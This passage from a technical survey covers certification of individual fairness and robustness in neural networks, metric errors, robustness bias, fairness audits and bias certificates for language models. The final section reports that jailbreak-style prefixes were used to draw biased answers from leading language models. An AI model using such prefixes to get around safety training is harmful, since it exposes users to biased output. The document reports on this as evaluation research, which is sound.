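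*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) certifies decisions instead of probabilities. It combines two copies of the network into one that takes a pair of people as input and outputs 0 if the copies agree and 1 if they disagree. An ordinary verifier can then search for a similar pair with an output of 1. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Similarity is defined by a separate tolerance for each feature. The sensitive attribute may take any value, other categorical features must match, and numerical features may differ slightly.

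On Adult, local checks showed that one network had no counterexample near any of the training data, but the paired search certified only 66% of the input space. Khedr and Shoukry calculate this share by dividing the space into one part for each combination of categorical features and counting the parts without a counterexample. It is not a share of people, since some parts may contain nobody and a single unfairly treated pair makes a whole part fail.

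They trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units. The table gives percentages for the rule that allows small numerical differences.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary / fair | Certified parts, ordinary / fair |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6 / 82.3 | 6.4 / 100 |
| German | 75.3 / 73.0 | 8.6 / 95.1 |
| COMPAS | 68.3 / 65.1 | 11.1 / 100 |
| Law School | 87.6 / 79.9 | 6.9 / 51.9 |

This rule is stricter than it looks. If numerical features vary continuously and the tolerance covers them, the chain argument about global robustness applies within each part, so everyone in a certified part gets the same decision, whatever their age or working hours. A score of 100% then means that the decision depends only on categorical features. The training penalty also encourages uniform decisions, because it bounds the difference in output between *any* two inputs, similar or not, and reaches zero only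 for a constant network. The rule is much less restrictive if it allows only the sensitive attribute to change. With that version, the share of certified parts on Adult rose from 1.8% to 97.9%, also with an accuracy of 82.3%.

### Bounds on average unfairness in a population

Global guarantees also cover people who will never apply. Wicker and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. They argue that such cases make the problem needlessly hard, so they certify fairness for realistic populations instead.

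The method first computes a local bound by enclosing everyone similar to x in a box and applying interval bound propagation. It then considers every population within a Wasserstein distance γ of the observed sample. To cover all of them, it enlarges the boxes, subject to a limit on their average enlargement, and finds the enlargement that maximizes the average bound.

The experiments used US census data, networks with two layers of 256 units, a similarity radius of 0.05 and γ = 0.1. With ordinary training, the bound on the average difference in output was at or near 1, which is uninformative. The strictest fair training reduced the bound to 0.042 for predicting income, 0.067 for employment and 0.071 for health insurance. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5% for income, from 80.9% to 72.4% for employment and from 72.1% to 68.1% for health insurance.

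A bound on the average still allows severe individual cases. Among 1,000 people, a bound of 0.042 allows 42 to be certain of approval while a similar person is certain of refusal, if the other 958 see no difference. Estimating the average from a sample of 1,000 also adds an error of up to 0.043 at 95% confidence by Wicker and colleagues' formula, about as large as the bound for income.

Their definition of the metric also has a gap, because it uses the inverse of S, and the learned matrix that removes sensitive directions has no inverse. The box lets feature i change by up to the similarity radius times √Sᵢᵢ. In the earlier loan example, every entry of S is 0.5, so at a radius of 0.05 the box allows changes of up to about 0.035 in income and debt. But the two applicants at distance zero under the learned metric differ by 0.5 on both features. The published bounds therefore don't show that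 the certificates cover large changes along sensitive directions.

### Trying to stay fair throughout training

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to avoid verifying the trained network by starting with a network proven fair and training it in a way meant to preserve that fairness. They require that changing only the sensitive attribute never changes the decision. Under this requirement, two people with slightly different incomes don't count as similar, so the chain argument doesn't apply.

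They set the initial weights close to zero and check the network with an existing fairness verifier, which proved all six of their starting networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes. On four of the six datasets, the starting accuracy equals the share of the more common answer in Ruoss and colleagues' test sets, so the networks probably give everyone the same answer, which makes them easy to prove fair. Trained networks are much harder to verify. When the verifier's developers ran it on 25 of them, it proved none fair, finding counterexamples for 19 and reaching no answer for 6.

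During training, the method uses *randomised response*, which keeps each person's true sensitive value with a set probability and otherwise replaces it with a different one picked at random. With two groups and a probability of 1/2, the network's input for this value is pure noise. The method chooses the probability so that certain weight updates are zero on average.

The theorem is that a fair network is "expected to be individually fair" after such an update, and its proof treats the update as small and approximately linear. This doesn't support Zhang and Sun's conclusion that training guarantees fairness. Suppose the weight on s starts at 0 and each update moves it up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. Its expected value stays at 0, but after 10,000 updates the weight is typically about 1 away from 0, more than the 0.6 that made the loan model discriminate. Larger batches reduce this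 drift but don't eliminate it.

The test results are nevertheless good. Zhang and Sun trained networks with five hidden layers on six datasets, and no decision changed when they changed the sensitive attribute of each person in the test sets. Accuracy was 4.8 points lower than with ordinary training on COMPAS and at most half a point lower on the other datasets. Training on Adult took only 2% longer than usual. These results cover only the people in the test sets, and a proof for all inputs would require a verifier to check the final network.

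Their comparison with earlier methods is less reliable. For Law School, they report that an ordinary network treated 25.6% of people fairly and that the method of Ruoss and colleagues treated 51.1% fairly. These are exactly the shares that Ruoss and colleagues could *certify* under a similar rule. If Zhang and Sun took their figures from that work, they counted everyone without a certificate as treated unfairly.

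The five methods prove different things, so their percentages aren't comparable.

| Method | Who the guarantee covers | What counts as similar | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | Everyone similar to one given person (local) | Logical rules on the features | Changes of decision |
| Benussi and colleagues | Every pair (global) | Weighted norm, Mahalanobis distance or learned features | Largest difference in probability |
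| Khedr and Shoukry | Every pair in the certified parts (global) | A tolerance for each feature | Changes of decision |
| Wicker and colleagues | Populations near the sample, on average | Weighted norm or Mahalanobis distance | Average difference in output |
| Zhang and Sun | Every pair (global), but only in expectation | Records that differ only in the sensitive attribute | Changes of decision |

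### How an error in the metric affects the guarantee

All these proofs take the metric as given. Suppose the lender uses a metric d, the right one is d\*, and the two never differ by more than η. If the model is L-Lipschitz under d, then

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) ≤ L·(d\*(x, x′) + η).

The error in the metric can therefore increase the difference in scores that the guarantee allows by up to L·η. With L = 4 and η = 0.05, two people who are identical under the right metric could still receive scores that differ by 0.2. In the ε-δ form, the error reduces the radius instead. With the same η, a certificate at ε = 0.1 covers every pair whose true distance is within 0.05, but it may miss pairs between 0.05 and 0.1 apart. If η is larger than ε, no pair is sure to be covered.

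An error in d weakens the guarantee only if it makes d too large for some pair, because the certificate may then leave out people who deserve equal treatment. For example, giving s a weight of 1 when it should be 0 makes η equal to 1 for otherwise identical people from different groups, which allows a difference of at least 4 in score. If d is too small, the certificate is still valid but also covers people who aren't similar, which may reduce accuracy. The metric that ignored the difference between (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) may have this problem.

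An error that is proportional to the true distance does less harm. If d is never more than 20% too large, a certificate at ε = 0.1 covers all pairs within a true distance of 0.1/1.2 ≈ 0.083, and people at a true distance of zero still get equal scores. But this bound assumes that d never gives a positive distance to two people who should be at distance zero, which is the mistake that matters most.

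In practice, nobody knows η, because measuring it would require the right metric. Ehyaei and colleagues analyse a causal metric estimated from N examples, assuming that its largest error shrinks as N grows. In the simplest version of their theorem, the metric's error adds at most 2L times its size to the gap between the trained model's worst-case average loss and that of the best possible model, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This bound concerns an average over the population and gives no certificate for an individual. It also assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus independent noise, with no hidden common causes. If the causal model leaves out a link from group membership to income, more data won't correct the distances that depend on that link.

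## When a robust model still treats people unfairly

Robust error compares each output with the true answer, while individual fairness compares two people's outputs with each other. A model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. The loan model with a group attribute approved one applicant and declined another who differed only in that attribute, although both decisions were stable. If both applicants would repay, the model passes a robustness test on the approved applicant despite treating the two differently. Declining both would pass a fairness test because they would get the same answer, but both decisions would be wrong.

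Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, combine the two requirements. A model has *robust individual fairness* at a person if, after every permitted change, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the true answer for that person and for everyone similar. (They call the tolerance ε, but it limits the error in the output, not the size of the input change.)

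Everyone is similar to themselves, so this definition implies robustness within δ. It also implies fairness within 2δ, because two outputs within δ of the same true answer can't be more than 2δ apart. If the right interest rate for two people is 5% and δ is one percentage point, the definition allows a model to charge one person 4% and the other 6%. The proof requires an error measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, but cross-entropy, which Li and colleagues give as an example in their definition, doesn't satisfy it.

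The converse holds in a weaker form. If the model is robust within δ for one person, and its outputs for two people differ by at most K times the distance d between them, the error for the other person is at most δ + K·d. The K·d term is zero for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute if the metric puts them at distance zero. Without such a fairness condition, the lender has to test both people for robustness. In the opening example, the model passes only because nobody tested the declined applicant, who would also have repaid.

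Li and colleagues tested four language models that classify text. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an attack failed to cause a violation, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Robustness | Individual fairness | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 70.4 (3) | 97.2 (4) | 60.5 (1) |
| BERT | 71.3 (2) | 97.7 (1) | 59.2 (2) |
| RoBERTa | 70.0 (4) | 97.5 (2) | 58.0 (3) |
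| DistilBERT | 71.7 (1) | 97.2 (3) | 57.4 (4) |

DistilBERT ranks first for robustness but last on the joint measure. The fairness scores differ by only half a point and the robustness scores by 1.7 points, so without margins of error, the order could be due to chance.

Targeted attacks give clearer evidence. When the researchers aimed to keep one person's prediction correct and flip the other's, robustness stayed at 93.2% on average while fairness fell to 81.9%. When they aimed to make both predictions wrong, robustness fell to 71.3% and fairness stayed at 93.9%.

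### Deciding which texts mean the same

Li and colleagues create a similar person by swapping words from a list of sensitive terms, such as "he" and "she", and leaving everything else unchanged. For other edits, one language model generates 10 to 20 synonyms for each of the 1,000 most common words. A second model estimates the probability that the original text implies the edited one, and the probability of the reverse. The method accepts an edit if the product of these probabilities is at least 0.8. It accepts replacing "Cambodia" with "Kampuchea" but rejects replacing "China" with "Guangzhou", a Chinese city, even though language models represent the latter two words by similar vectors.

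The results depend on the test used to accept edits. When Li and colleagues used vector similarity instead, the joint score on a set of income records fell from 69.4% to 51.3%. But the average product of the two probabilities was then only 0.33, so some of the apparent failures may have come from edits that changed the meaning.

All these scores assume that permitted edits never change the true answer. The second model can be wrong about this, especially for rare names and specialised terms. Swapping sensitive terms raises a different problem. In the income records, the true answer is what a real person earned, and nobody knows what that person would have earned with a different race or sex. Giving both versions of a record the same answer is therefore a decision about how the model should behave.

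### Bias or general instability

The attack can also edit the two texts differently, for instance by replacing "talk" with "discuss" in one and "chat" in the other. This raised the rate at which the attack flipped only the similar person's prediction from 7.9% with identical edits to 18.0%. But the difference in outcome may then come from the wording rather than gender.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how much of an apparent gender effect such instability can explain. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also repeated a published study of treatment advice, comparing each change with paraphrases that altered a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant,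 and none of the 5 concerned gender. The study had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects.

The same approach did find bias in a larger set of biographies. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the odds that a model would choose "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%. This rarely changed the model's answer, because it usually favoured one profession by a wide margin.

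A model violates an individual fairness requirement whenever it gives two similar people different answers, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, since removing gender from the input won't fix a model whose answers also change when the input is harmlessly paraphrased.

### Unequal robustness between groups

A model that meets an individual fairness condition can still protect some groups better than others. The loan model ignores group membership, and its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 4 for everyone. Suppose approved applicants in one group are typically at (0.8, 0.3), with a margin of 0.5, and those in a second group are typically at (0.8, 0.4), with a margin of 0.2. The certified radius is then typically 0.5/4 = 0.125 in the first group and 0.2/4 = 0.05 in the second.

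If errors in the records can shift income and debt by up to 0.1 each, the typical applicant in the first group still gets the loan. For the typical applicant in the second group, recording income 0.1 too low and debt 0.1 too high reduces the score to −0.2, and the lender declines. The lender would approve both applicants if their records were correct, so approval rates and accuracy don't reveal the difference.

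Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this *robustness bias*. For each group, they plot the share of members whom the model classifies correctly and who are more than τ away from a change of prediction, as the distance τ increases. The area under this curve is the group's average distance, counting misclassified members as zero. In the lending example, the averages are 0.125 and 0.05, so the second group is 60% less robust.

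Nanda and colleagues trained networks on five image datasets, including UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. On UTKFace, the networks predicted age groups, a task the researchers themselves call flawed. Faces labelled "black" tended to be less robust than the others in every network, and faces labelled "asian" more robust. Some other gaps varied between networks, so both the data and the model seem to matter.

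These gaps are hard to measure because attacks and randomized smoothing only approximate how far an input must move to change the prediction. On a simple model where this distance can be calculated exactly, attacks got the direction of the gap right for 125 of 151 groups and smoothing for 101, while guessing would get about half right. To prove a gap, the lender would have to find successful attacks in one group at distances where comparable members of the other group have certificates.

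A penalty on the difference in robustness between groups reduced the measured gaps. But the penalty also falls if the more robust group becomes less robust, so an assessor needs to see the figures for each group. The assessor also needs enough test data for each group, because the margin for sampling error is larger when a group is small.

### How robust training can widen gaps

Adversarial training can make some classes much less accurate than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without it, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The table gives error rates in percent for the two hardest and two easiest classes. They measured robust error with an attack, and it was 100% for all four classes after ordinary training.

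| Class | Ordinary error, ordinary training | Ordinary error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

The gap in ordinary error between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, although every class has the same number of images. Errors on cats were about six times as common as errors on cars in both cases, so the wider gap could simply reflect lower overall accuracy.

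Xu and colleagues address this possibility with a theorem about two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose each input is a single number. One class is Gaussian with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The threshold with the lowest ordinary error is −0.34. At a radius of 1, this threshold's robust error is 25% in both classes.

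Minimising the average robust error moves the threshold to 0.24. This lowers the average robust error to 23%, but the error is 11% in the compact class and 35% in the spread-out class. Ordinary error falls from 5% to 1% in the compact class and rises from 12% to 19% in the spread-out class. Robust training can thus create a large gap between classes with little change in average accuracy, and a limit on overall robust error alone does not prevent this.

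To reduce the gaps, Xu and colleagues repeatedly measure each class's errors on separate validation data. If a class does much worse than average, they give its ordinary errors more weight or train it with a larger radius. On CIFAR-10, doing both reduced the worst class's robust error from 82.7% to 69.5% and its ordinary error from 33.8% to 26.8%, but average ordinary error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. Giving more weight to a class's boundary errors didn't work as well, because it increased that class's ordinary error.

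Later work tried other remedies. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), for example, balances classes as both the source and the target of misclassifications. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory. These results concern classes of images. Xu and colleagues warn that robust face identification might protect ethnic groups unequally, but their experiments don't test this.

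### Group fairness

*Group fairness* compares averages between groups, for example by requiring equal approval rates. Individual fairness doesn't imply group fairness. The lender's rule, which approves each applicant with probability 0.5 + F/2, is individually fair under a metric equal to twice the ℓ∞ distance. But if everyone in one group is at (0.8, 0.3) and everyone in another is at (0.7, 0.4), the approval rates are 75% for the first group and 55% for the second.

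The groups are 0.2 apart under the metric, so the difference of 20 percentage points is the largest possible. In general, the approval rates can differ by at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups, by the same pairing argument as for a changing population. Individual fairness therefore guarantees similar rates only if the groups have similar members.

Equal approval rates don't imply individual fairness either. The lender could approve the most creditworthy half of one group and the least creditworthy half of the other.

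Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) prove in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that a process can be unfair even when each of its steps is fair. Suppose a bank picks one of ten neighbourhoods at random and invites its residents to apply for a loan. It approves every applicant if the neighbourhood is Northside and none otherwise. Everyone has the same 10% chance of an invitation, and everyone who applies in the same round gets the same decision, but only Northside residents can get a loan. Certifying each step separately would not detect this unfairness.

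### Fairness audits on changed data

Auditors who lack a proof of individual fairness often check for it by comparing each person's prediction with the predictions for the most similar records in a dataset. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies how the audit's result can change when the records change slightly but the predictions stay the same.

If each record moves by up to ε, the distance between two records can change by up to 2ε, because both can move. The farthest of a person's k nearest neighbours can therefore end up 2ε farther away, while the closest record outside that set ends up 2ε closer. The set of neighbours is certain to stay the same only if these two distances originally differ by more than 4ε.

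Suppose an auditor compares an approved applicant only with the nearest record, which is 0.05 away, and the next record is 0.08 away. The gap is 0.03, so changes of less than 0.0075 in each record can't change which one is nearest. Larger changes could replace an approved neighbour with a declined one. The audit would then report unequal treatment even though no decision had changed.

Replacing one neighbour affects the audit less when there are more neighbours. If the audit scores each comparison between 0 and 1 and averages the scores over k neighbours, Maity proves that the result changes by at most the number of neighbours that enter or leave, divided by k. Replacing one neighbour out of ten counts as two changes, so the bound is 0.2, although the average can move by at most 0.1.

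Maity tested the theory on three datasets, with random changes of up to 0.05 in each record. Distances changed by at most 0.033 on Adult, 0.038 on a bank marketing dataset and 0.066 on COMPAS, all below the limit of 0.1. Neighbourhoods and audit results were both least stable on COMPAS.

Keeping the predictions fixed makes sense if only the auditor's copy of the data contains errors. If the model also receives the changed records and its output has a Lipschitz constant L, the difference between two people's outputs can change by up to a further 2Lε.

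A stable audit may still compare the wrong people, because if the distance it uses between people includes race, two people who differ only in race may never count as neighbours.

### Bias certificates for language models

Current methods cannot prove even local fairness for large language models in practice. Verifiers become too imprecise on models of this size, and *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes smoothed language models as impractical because they take far more computation to run. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the probability that a model's answers are unbiased.

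One test for bias starts with a few prompts that differ only in a demographic term, such as "woman" or "man", which should not affect the answer. The test draws a random prefix and adds it to all the prompts, and a bias detector compares the model's answers. After n draws, the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for counts of successes, bounds the probability that a new draw gives unbiased answers. If 100 draws all give unbiased answers, this probability is at least 96.4% with 95% confidence.

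The prefixes are either random tokens or variations on known jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safety training. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the jailbreak variations easily drew biased answers from leading models of the time. Larger models were not consistently less biased.

This certificate concerns a random draw from a stated distribution, so it describes average behaviour. A worst-case guarantee would have to cover every prefix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prefixes of ten tokens. If one in a billion causes biased answers, 100 random draws will almost certainly miss them all, but an attacker could still find one of the roughly 10³⁸ harmful prefixes by searching. Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but its guarantee rests on a theorem, and no similar theorem connects a language model's answers under different prefixes.

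The bound also depends on the bias detector. If the detector misses half of the biased cases, a true rate of 4% is measured as 2%. The certificate covers only the chosen prompts and prefix distribution, so a different use of the model needs a new certificate. *Lumos* (2025), a later certification system, covers counterfactual bias along with other properties, such as whether a model reveals private information.
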